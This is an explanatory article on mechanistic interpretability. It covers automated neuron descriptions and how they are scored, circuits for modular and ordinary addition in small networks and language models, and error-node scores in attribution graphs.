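Writing a program for every neuron in a language model would take far too long. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated a faster version of the task for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 neurons. They had GPT-4 write a short description of each neuron from passages that strongly activated it. In a step called simulation, GPT-4 then received only the description and some passages, and estimated the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is essentially the correlation between the simulated and true activations.

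Suppose a neuron's description is "mentions of the Titanic", and the scoring passage has five tokens. These numbers are invented.

| Token | True activation | Simulated | Rescaled | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| great | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Titanic | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| port | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The correlation is 0.97, which is excellent. The simulator's scale is unrelated to the neuron's units, so predicting the activation requires a fitted slope and intercept, here 0.75 and 0.5. Even after that fit, the prediction for "port" is only a quarter of the true value. This error barely lowers the correlation because one large activation accounts for most of the variance. If the neuron usually responds to words about sea travel, the same error will recur on every passage about a harbour.

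The choice of passages also affects the score. On a mixture of strongly activating and random passages, Bills and colleagues found that 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, a correlation that corresponds to about half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49). On random passages alone, the share fell to about 0.2%. Random text contains few strong activations, so the score depends mostly on weak ones, which the descriptions were not written to cover.

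A low score does not show whether the description or the simulator is at fault. Researchers can test the simulator by building an artificial neuron with a known rule, such as "1 on the names of days and 0 elsewhere", and giving the simulator the correct description. Any error then comes from the simulator. They can also run a second, stronger simulator on the description that scored low. Errors that both simulators make on the same tokens probably come from the description, particularly if a person reading it would make them too.

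### Confident descriptions that failed

Later in 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested the GPT-4 descriptions differently, treating each one as a claim that the neuron is active on all the strings that refer to a concept and on no others. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" might be active on Monday to Friday and on "payday", but not on Saturday or Sunday. Five of the seven predicted activations then occur, and the description misses one of the six real ones. The description could still get a high simulation score on business news, where weekends are seldom mentioned.

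Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among the descriptions with the highest confidence scores. They also changed the neurons' activations and found little or no corresponding change in how the model handled the concept. A good simulation score was therefore weak evidence that a description was accurate, and even weaker evidence that the neuron had the described function.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which dealt mainly with image models, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) identified a reason for such failures. Descriptions are usually based on a neuron's highest activations, which account for only a small part of its causal effect. The inputs that produce lower activations are often quite different, so they cannot be predicted from the top examples.

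In every 1,000 images, a neuron might have an activation of 100 on one image of a terrier, 5 on 100 images of other furry animals, and 0 on the rest. The description "terriers" fits every top example, but it predicts 0 for the other animals and so is 5 too low on each of them. Those animals account for 500 of the total activation of 600. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead. For this neuron, the rule would be 5 × (furry animal) + 95 × (terrier), which gives the right activation for both groups.

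These studies tested descriptions of older networks, and GPT-4 wrote the ones for the language model. The arithmetic still holds, but the error rates from 2023 are weak evidence about the descriptions that current systems write for current models.

Tigges and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result in November 2026. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, neurons influence later computation mostly when they are strongly active, and short descriptions predict strong activations more precisely than weaker ones. The two findings are compatible because "strong" covers different ranges. Tigges and colleagues count activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is 60,000 tokens in every million. A description based on the top 20 passages could fit those 20 and miss most of the 60,000. The models also differ, and a neuron in an image network may well spread its effect over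 weaker activations than one in a large language model.

Model size also seems to matter. The finding that a model performs almost as well without its weakest neuron activations comes from a single mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs and uses only a few of them on each token. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left an additional expert, which is always active, untouched.

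inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their prediction loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Both trends bear on descriptions. The weak activations that descriptions tend to miss matter less in larger models as a share of the whole, while an analyst who wants to account for a single token has many more neurons to describe.

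### The 2026 dispute over single-meaning neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had mostly described neurons badly. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, had been described as responding to cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata describes it as a detector of V-shaped contours. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, which could not be predicted from the old description, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

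The errors left by the rule "cat faces and car fronts" led to a better rule, "V shapes". An activation on a flame is an unexplained positive error under the first rule but a correct prediction under the second. Cammarata calls the general pattern *recursive generalization*, meaning that a neuron comes to respond to additional, related inputs during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

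Another error came from the measuring tool. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that many of the activations behind them came just before the word "boat". The tool could not show this pattern because it looked only at the text before each token.

Cammarata made a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B to see how common single-purpose neurons are. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron either adds a fixed vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. The audit counted each sign as a separate *pole*, which can have its own meaning. About 90% of the poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The results were similar for models with up to trillions of parameters.

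In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the 90% is not directly comparable to the 1.7% from 2023. The network, unit and criterion all differ. The 2023 figure counts neurons whose simulated activations correlated with the true ones above a threshold, while the audit counts poles whose activations seem to share a theme. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the increase. Better tools and a looser criterion both contributed to it, but the figure does not show how much each did.

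A central objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He also thought several of its examples still seemed to have more than one meaning. The International Business Times reported that Nanda found Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

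Cammarata partly concedes the point about definitions. The share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. Including weaker activations mostly adds related meanings. For the Titanic neuron, these are general stories of voyages and the steam engines of the period. Cammarata regards the percentage as a rough guide and would prefer to treat each neuron separately.

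Testing predictions can settle some of this disagreement, because a looser description makes more predictions that could be wrong. "V shapes" covers flames and foxes, which "cat faces and car fronts" misses, but it also implies that the neuron activates on every other V shape. If the neuron is inactive on many of them, the broader description has replaced one kind of error with another. An auditor who looks for a theme only among inputs that activate the neuron will miss these failures. Finding them requires new inputs that fit the theme, chosen without looking at the activations.

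According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does may not give a complete picture. In a fanciful example, a neuron for pointed objects could combine with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. The logic is sound, because a later unit can respond to a pair of activations in a way that neither neuron's description suggests, even if each description predicts its own neuron perfectly. Only a description of the connections between neurons can remove this problem.

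In November 2026, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap reported contrary evidence, though about a different property. They examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the word "John" on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about the writer of the Gospel of John. The neuron appears to have two unrelated meanings when judged by what activates it, but only one when judged by its output. Its automated description covers only when the neuron is active and does not mention John.

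The finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once is about their outputs. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so a description of its single output is easier to get right than a description of what triggers it. But an analyst who knows that a neuron writes "John" still doesn't know which prompts will activate it, and a circuit's prediction of the activation depends on that.

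### From one main job to the size of an activation

Cammarata's audit and the Anthropic study both concern what a neuron means, but a neuron with one clear meaning can still have activations that are hard to predict. Suppose a neuron is active on the four passages in a sample of 100 that mention the Titanic, with activations of 2, 5, 8 and 9, and is inactive on the other 96. The description "the Titanic" identifies exactly the active passages but doesn't distinguish among them, so the best prediction for all four is their mean activation, 6.

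Over the whole sample, the squared errors add up to 30 and the squared distances of the true activations from their mean add up to about 168, so R-squared is 0.82. On the four active passages alone, R-squared is 0. The description predicts when the neuron is active but not how strongly. It therefore doesn't help explain a circuit that depends on the difference between activations of 2 and 9, perhaps because a later neuron has a threshold at 5.

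Activation size is even harder to predict for gated neurons, because their activation is a product of two factors. If a description leads the analyst to estimate both factors 20% too low, the predicted activation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the true value, or 36% too low. The absolute error grows in proportion to the activation, so it is largest on the strongly activating inputs, which matter most.

Tigges and colleagues tested these properties separately. Their judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text. This is an easier test than using related text, such as passages about other shipwrecks for a Titanic neuron. They also had AI agents use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The drawings for InceptionV1's curve detectors similarly produced activations up to 24 standard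 deviations above the average on photographs. Both results show that the description names something that activates the neuron, but the neuron could still often be active for other reasons.

Simulation comes closest to testing size. Tigges and colleagues used simulated activations to recover 73% of the recoverable ablation damage. If at most 80% of the damage were recoverable, for instance, that would be 58% of the total. Unlike R-squared, this measure weights each error by its effect on the model's predictions. It also applies to stretches of text where the neuron is strongly active, which is where descriptions work best.

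A description can still be useful when it predicts the size of a neuron's activation poorly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Detection does not require a rule that predicts the activation's value, because the activation only has to tend to be higher on harmful text than on other text.

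An analyst who has only a description can sort its residual errors into three groups, each of which calls for a different repair.

| Error | What it looks like | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missed activation | Prediction near zero, true value high | Add a further trigger to the description |
| False alarm | Prediction high, true value near zero | Narrow the description, or add the condition that blocks the neuron |
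| Wrong size | Both well above zero but different | Replace the sentence with a graded rule or a set of weighted inputs |

Tigges and colleagues examined a neuron that responds to Colorado and, on rare occasions, to tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would produce the first kind of error, a missed activation, when the neuron fires on a passage about a tornado in Kansas. If the second trigger is rare, it may take a large random sample to reveal the error.

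Errors in the predicted size of an activation are the hardest to fix by rewording the description. "Strongly active on the ship's name, moderately on its passengers, weakly on other liners" is better than "the Titanic", but turning "strongly", "moderately" and "weakly" into numbers requires fitting constants, which the analyst should do on separate data. It may then be simpler to compute the activation from the neuron's inputs and their weights, and use the description only as a label.

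## A worked case: neurons that add numbers

Researchers can most easily compute an activation from a rule when they know exactly what the network has to do. The best-studied example is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number (the modulus). On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 4. Researchers have written formulas for individual neurons in small networks trained on this task, examined what the formulas missed, and then tried similar formulas on language models that do ordinary addition.

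### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It memorised those first and began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

They concluded that the trained network places numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. With a modulus of 5, each step of 1 is a fifth of a turn, or 72°. To add 3 and 4, the network starts with the cosine and sine of 216° (−0.81 and −0.59) and of 288° (0.31 and −0.95). A standard identity then gives the cosine of the combined angle:

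cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81.

The matching identity for the sine gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2, which is the correct remainder for 3 + 4. Finally, the network scores each answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

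With a modulus of 113, a single circle gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes. At frequency 14, each step is 14/113 of a turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 is almost a full turn from the right one and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The two scores add to 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer. The network uses five frequencies, and a weighted sum of the corresponding waves explained 95% of the variance of its logits.

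### A formula for each neuron

The identity requires multiplying a wave in the first number, a, by a wave in the second, b. Nanda and colleagues therefore fitted each neuron's activation with a constant, the terms cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the products of pairs of those terms, all at one frequency. Here w is the angle a wave advances when its number increases by one. The formula explained more than 85% of the variance of the activation for 433 of the 512 neurons.

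Even if the account is right, such a formula cannot explain all of a neuron's variance. A ReLU neuron with the pre-activation cos(wa) + cos(wb) has a sharp bend at zero, which the formula's smooth terms cannot reproduce exactly, but the best fit still explains 98.6% of its variance. A neuron at 85% must therefore differ from this ideal in some other way, perhaps because it has a bias that keeps it inactive on most inputs or because it responds to a second frequency. Calculating this maximum first would have shown which neurons to examine more closely.

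Nanda and colleagues then removed the unexplained part in several ways and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answer.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000241 |
| 433 neurons replaced by their formulas | 0.000000248 |
| Neurons restricted to waves in a + b at the five frequencies | 0.000000055 |
| Logits restricted to the five frequencies | 0.000000072 |
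| The ten directions that carry those waves removed from the neuron layer | 5.27 |

The second row is a weak test of the formulas because the 79 poorly fitted neurons kept their true activations. The third row is more informative. In the ideal neuron above, the separate waves in a and b account for 74% of the variance, and the wave in a + b for only 11%. A prediction that keeps only the a + b wave has a fraction of variance unexplained of 0.89, yet a similar restriction on the real neurons improved the loss. Most of what a neuron does here is irrelevant to the answer once the network has summed over all its neurons. The improvement is tiny in practical terms because the original network already assigned almost all of the probability to the right answer.

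Earlier in training, the unexplained part did matter because it contained the memorised answers. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the logits during the memorisation phase, the loss on the training questions still fell as training went on. An analyst who knew only the rotation formula could have detected the memorisation by comparing the formula's errors on training questions and unseen ones, because a memorised answer improves the logits only for questions the network has trained on.

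The formula fitted some other networks less well. One network, trained on 80% of the questions, was more than 99.95% accurate, but the weighted sum of waves explained only 63.9% of the variance of its logits. It explained between 91% and 99% for the networks trained on 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Nanda and colleagues found only two important frequencies in the outlier and counted it as a variant of the same algorithm. The shortfall could have come from a missed frequency or from a wave whose height depends on something the formula ignores. Splitting the leftover logits into waves would distinguish the two, because a missed frequency would appear as a new peak.

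### The neuron layer as numerical integration

The fitted formulas describe each neuron's output, but they do not explain how a layer of ReLU neurons produces the products that the identity needs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies this question in one-layer transformers that add modulo 59, with attention fixed so that the two numbers always get equal weight. Earlier researchers had checked what the ReLU layer computes by running it on every possible input.

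Fixed attention makes the network average the two numbers' positions on the circle. The average of two points keeps the direction halfway between them, but it lies closer to the centre the further apart they are. A neuron's pre-activation is then roughly

cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ),

where φ is a phase, or shift, that differs from neuron to neuron. Yip and colleagues found that one frequency explained more than 96% of the variance of the pre-activation for most neurons. They also found that a neuron's effect on the logit of answer c follows a wave with almost exactly twice the phase, cos(wc + 2φ).

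If there were infinitely many neurons with every possible phase, their summed contribution would be an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full turn. This is the score that the rotation algorithm needs. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with a height given by the curve at its phase and a width given by its weights.

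The size and sign of the error depend on where the neurons' phases fall relative to the peak of the curve. For the right answer, the exact value is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons give 0.785 if one phase falls on the peak and 0.601 if the peak lies halfway between two phases. The peak moves with a + b, so the same eight neurons over-predict for some sums and under-predict for others. Sixteen neurons with one phase on the peak give 0.693. An analyst can recognise this source of error because the error varies periodically with a + b and shrinks as the number of neurons grows.

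For the four frequencies in their main network, Yip and colleagues found an actual error of 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. The error arises partly because the phases are unevenly spaced (at one frequency, the gaps average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049) and partly because the output phase is only approximately twice the input phase. As a step towards proofs about accuracy, they also derived limits on the error without running every input, but these were much looser, at 48% to 70%. They could not efficiently account for the way errors from overlapping rectangles partly cancel errors from the gaps next to them.

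### The frequency that the fit missed

The integral leaves out the factor that comes from averaging two positions. If we include it, the logits at each frequency should follow

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues named this the "pizza" algorithm in 2023 to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, whose logits have no factor that depends on a − b. Yip and colleagues fitted the logit formulas for both algorithms to a network that should have followed the pizza algorithm. The pizza formula, although derived from the mechanism, fitted worse, with an R-squared of 0.86 compared with 0.98 for the clock formula.

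They located the discrepancy by splitting ReLU into a linear half, x/2, and an absolute-value half, |x|/2. When they kept only the absolute-value half's contribution, the pizza formula's R-squared rose to 0.99 and the clock formula's fell to 0.85. The pizza mechanism was therefore right for that half, and the discrepancy came from the linear half, which should have cancelled to zero.

It did not cancel because most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, exactly twice their main one. The phase of this second wave is about twice the main phase, plus half a turn. Because this relationship is the same across neurons, their small contributions add up to an extra term in the logits proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

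This term compensates for a weakness of the pizza algorithm. When the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and the pizza factor is 0, so the network can hardly distinguish between answers. If the extra term is 0.3 times as strong as the main one, the combined factor is 0.3 for opposite numbers and 0.7 for equal ones, instead of 0 and 1. Strengthening the weakest cases makes the logits look much more like those of the clock algorithm.

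The single-frequency fit left less than 4% of the variance unexplained in most neurons, so the problem was easy to miss. Two checks would have exposed it sooner. Plotting the pizza formula's logit errors against a − b would show a regular curve, with the true logits exceeding the prediction most for opposite numbers. Splitting each neuron's leftover pre-activation into waves and comparing them across neurons would show the same doubled frequency repeatedly.

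Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks trained from 151 random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. Of the 100, 78 also had the doubled phase relationship at every main frequency with an R-squared above 0.9. The integration account applies to a majority of these networks, but an analyst still has to check it on each one.

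### How the neurons' errors cancel

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why so much of each neuron's activation has no effect on the answer. The paper's network had 512 neurons and no attention, and it added numbers modulo 23. When neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, each one adds to the logits a useful wave that peaks at the right answer and two unwanted waves whose positions depend on the neuron's phase. The unwanted waves cancel in the sum when the phases are spread evenly around the circle.

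Even with perfect cancellation, the formula has false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 3 + 9, the right answer is 12, and the false peaks are at 6 and 18. An analyst who assumed the clock algorithm would find the residual errors in the logits scattered when sorted by answer, but lined up when sorted by distance from 2a or 2b. These predictions are for an idealised network with squared inputs and exactly balanced phases, although He and colleagues found nearly balanced phases in their trained ReLU network.

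They also replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and several other functions, but fell to 4.1%, about chance level, with a straight line. This fits Yip and colleagues' finding that the absolute-value half carries out the main algorithm, while the linear half only adjusts it. The test is an easy way to find out which part of a nonlinear function an explanation has to describe.

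The neuron formulas also hold up in theory and in other networks, within limits. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with these wave-shaped weights and random phases gives the right answer with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. In *Assign and Add* (2026), the pre-activations of a neuron in a network trained on a related task match the theoretical wave almost perfectly. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on the task does not always produce a single frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) adds that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms, so a formula that fits one network may not fit another.

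### Helices in language models

Language models learn addition from ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They found that the models represent a number as a position on a line combined with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix. On the circle with period 10, 37 is 7 tenths of the way round and 48 is 8 tenths. Adding these rotations gives 15 tenths, or one full turn plus 5 tenths, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 85. On the circle with period 100, the rotations add up to 85 hundredths.

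Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running GPT-J on one sum and replacing the residual stream at the first number with a fitted version from another sum. They then measured how much the logit of the other sum's answer rose. They compared the nine-term helix with the nine directions along which the activations vary most, and repeated the test on other tasks.

| Task | True activation | Nine main directions | Helix |
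|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect on addition and does better than the general-purpose directions. It does worse than they do on the last three tasks, a result that testing on addition alone would have missed. This suggests that GPT-J's representations of numbers have structure that the helix lacks.

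Kantamneni and Tegmark then wrote a formula for the pre-activations of individual neurons. For each of a, b and a + b, it sums a linear term and four waves, one per period, which makes 27 constants per neuron. They fitted it to the 4,587 neurons that mattered most for the answer, about 1% of GPT-J's total. With those neurons running normally and all others held at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the true pre-activations with the fitted ones preserved roughly 75% of the performance, and the fit was generally better for the more influential neurons.

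The missing quarter is an overall figure, not broken down by neuron or sum. The work on modular addition suggests looking first for waves in a − b. The formula has waves in a, b and a + b but none in a − b, although multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b always produces waves in both a + b and a − b. Regressing the pre-activation errors on waves in a − b would test whether the neurons read such products from earlier layers.

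Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks to get from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the calculation. The helix for a + b also fitted Llama's activations less well than GPT-J's, and they thought Llama's gated neurons might use a modified algorithm.

Their work also shows that an explanation can account for almost all the variance in an activation and still be too imprecise for the task. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99, with an R-squared of 0.997, and tried to add numbers along it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, an R-squared of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and adding two numbers combines two such errors.

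### Mistakes of ten

Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. These are errors in the model's arithmetic, not residual errors in a circuit's prediction, so a good circuit should reproduce them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J's answers are sometimes 10 too low because it forgets to carry the 1. If so, the last digits of the two numbers should add up to 10 or more especially often when this error occurs, but the test showed no significant difference. They concluded that the fault lies in how the model reads the answer from the helix.

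The helix explains why GPT-J can easily be off by 10. An answer that is wrong by 10 sits at the same point as the right one on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Only the line and the circle with period 100 distinguish them, and on that circle the wrong answer still scores 0.81, compared with 1 for the right answer. GPT-J's logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would make answers that are 10 too low more common than those that are 10 too high. A researcher can test a circuit against the model's mistakes in this way because nobody fitted the formula to them.

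Nikankin and colleagues had offered a rival account, in which a model has no single algorithm for arithmetic and relies on a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises this as each neuron responding to particular arithmetic patterns, with many neurons together producing the answer. The two accounts can look alike, since a neuron that fires when the answer ends in 5 also has a period of 10. But a smooth wave fitted to the neuron's activations would leave different errors under each account. If the neuron follows such a wave, the errors should have no pattern in the last digit. If it follows a narrow rule, the wave will under-predict at the favoured digit and over-predict at the digits beside it.

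### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle, which might suggest addition modulo 12. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a question about months into a plain addition prompt, Llama often output the sum, such as 14.

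They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, choosing those whose outputs lay largely within the directions that carry the sum. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron pushes in its own direction around the circle, and the pushes add up to the position of the right answer.

Some of these neurons combine their inputs in a way that fills part of the gap Kantamneni and Tegmark left. For questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 gated neurons read one number through the first of their two weighted sums and the other number through the second, so the neuron itself does the multiplication. But for plain addition, every neuron read both numbers through both sums, which makes the calculation harder to separate.

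Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut Llama's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting the rest of the layer to zero left accuracy at 86%. Most of the 9-point drop came from sums in which both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues infer that their selection threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Lowering the threshold would show whether the added neurons have long periods and restore accuracy on large sums. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros would also test whether accuracy fell most on large sums only because zeroing removes the neurons' average contribution.

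Another patterned error appeared when Feucht and colleagues copied activations from the month questions into addition prompts. Llama sometimes answered 114 when the expected answer was 14. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama may never represent the hundreds digit in the month questions, because the sums are always small.

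A second method of selecting neurons can help check which ones are missing from the circuit. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by a quick estimate of their effect on the answer. The top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified for questions about weekdays, but only 17 of the 28 for addition. The two methods measure different things, so neither list is necessarily wrong. Neurons that appear on only one list are good candidates to add to the circuit or remove from it, to see whether the errors on large sums change.

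## Testing whether the unexplained part matters to the model

Because Nanda and colleagues had a formula for the part of each modular-addition neuron's activity that mattered, they could show that most of the activity was irrelevant to the answer. Nobody has such a formula for most behaviours of a language model, so an analyst has to change the unexplained part and see how the model's behaviour changes. Attribution graphs are convenient for this because they collect the unexplained part in error nodes.

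### Why a corrected graph always matches

An attribution graph has nodes for the active features, the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens and the dictionary's errors. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns and normalisation, so a feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. The feature is active only if that sum exceeds its threshold.

Each error node holds the difference between an MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction, for one layer and one token. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for it. If an early feature contributes 4 to a later feature's pre-activation and an error node contributes 1, the pre-activation is 5. Without the error node, the graph predicts 4, so the residual error is 1.

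Adding the errors back makes the graph match the model exactly, however bad the dictionary is. If the true output is 10 and the dictionary rebuilds 7, the error node holds 3. A dictionary with no features would also give a perfect match, because the error nodes would hold the whole output of every MLP. Since the match is guaranteed by arithmetic, it isn't evidence for the features.

The identity also holds only for the prompt that produced the graph, since the error terms are specific to that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes. Suppose the true output on a second prompt is 6 and the dictionary rebuilds 5. Adding the old error of 3 would give 8, which is off by 2, while the uncorrected output is off by only 1.

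For this reason, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats an attribution graph as a hypothesis until researchers confirm it by intervening on the original model. In its example, the graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas has a path from "Texas" features to the answer "Austin". When Anthropic researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the original model answered "Sacramento". This predicted change would probably not have appeared if the transcoder had misrepresented the model's computation.

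### Two scores for the error nodes

Before intervening, an analyst can estimate how much of a graph depends on its error nodes, using two scores introduced by Ameisen and colleagues. Both scores first divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target, so that each edge becomes a share of the target's input. Here is an invented graph with one token, two features and one output.

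| Node | Explained input | Input from an error node | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.8, from the token | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Feature 2 | 4, from feature 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Output logit | 3, from feature 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the *replacement score* as the fraction of paths from the tokens to the output that run entirely through features. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, so the score here is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54. The *completeness score* is the average explained share, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The output has weight 1, feature 2 has 0.75, and feature 1 has 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so the score is (0.75 + 0.60 + 0.54) / 2.35 = 0.80.

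The replacement score is lower because it penalises an error again at every later step, while completeness gives partial credit for each node. In this graph, the replacement score of 0.54 is also the fraction of the logit that remains when we delete the error nodes and recompute. Feature 1 falls from 2 to 1.8, feature 2 from 5 to 3.6, and the logit from 4 to 2.16.

That correspondence holds only because every contribution is positive and no feature drops below its threshold. Suppose a feature receives 4 from other features and +2 and −2 from two error nodes. Its explained share is 0.5, yet removing both error nodes leaves its pre-activation at 4. If a feature instead receives +50 and −49 from other features and +1 from an error node, its explained share is 0.99, but the error supplies half of its pre-activation of 2. The scores measure how much error passes through a graph, but an analyst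 still needs the signed sums to know how wrong a prediction is.

Scores also depend on the type of transcoder. A *per-layer transcoder* rebuilds the output of one MLP. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer ones. The completeness scores are nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths, which would explain the difference in replacement scores. If every step has an explained share of 0.8, the explained share is 0.64 for a two-step path and 0.41 for a four-step path.

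More recent open-source transcoders score higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The models and prompts differ from those of Ameisen and colleagues, so part of the gain may not come from the transcoders. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose as conversations lengthened from two turns to six, though the paper does not establish why. Scores from two graphs are therefore comparable only if the graphs use the same prompts.

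Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from several laboratories, add the output of every pruned feature to the error node at its layer and token, so that omissions lower the score. If an analyst prunes feature 1 from the invented graph, no path from the token remains, and the replacement score falls to 0 while completeness falls only to 0.43.

### Running the replacement model without corrections

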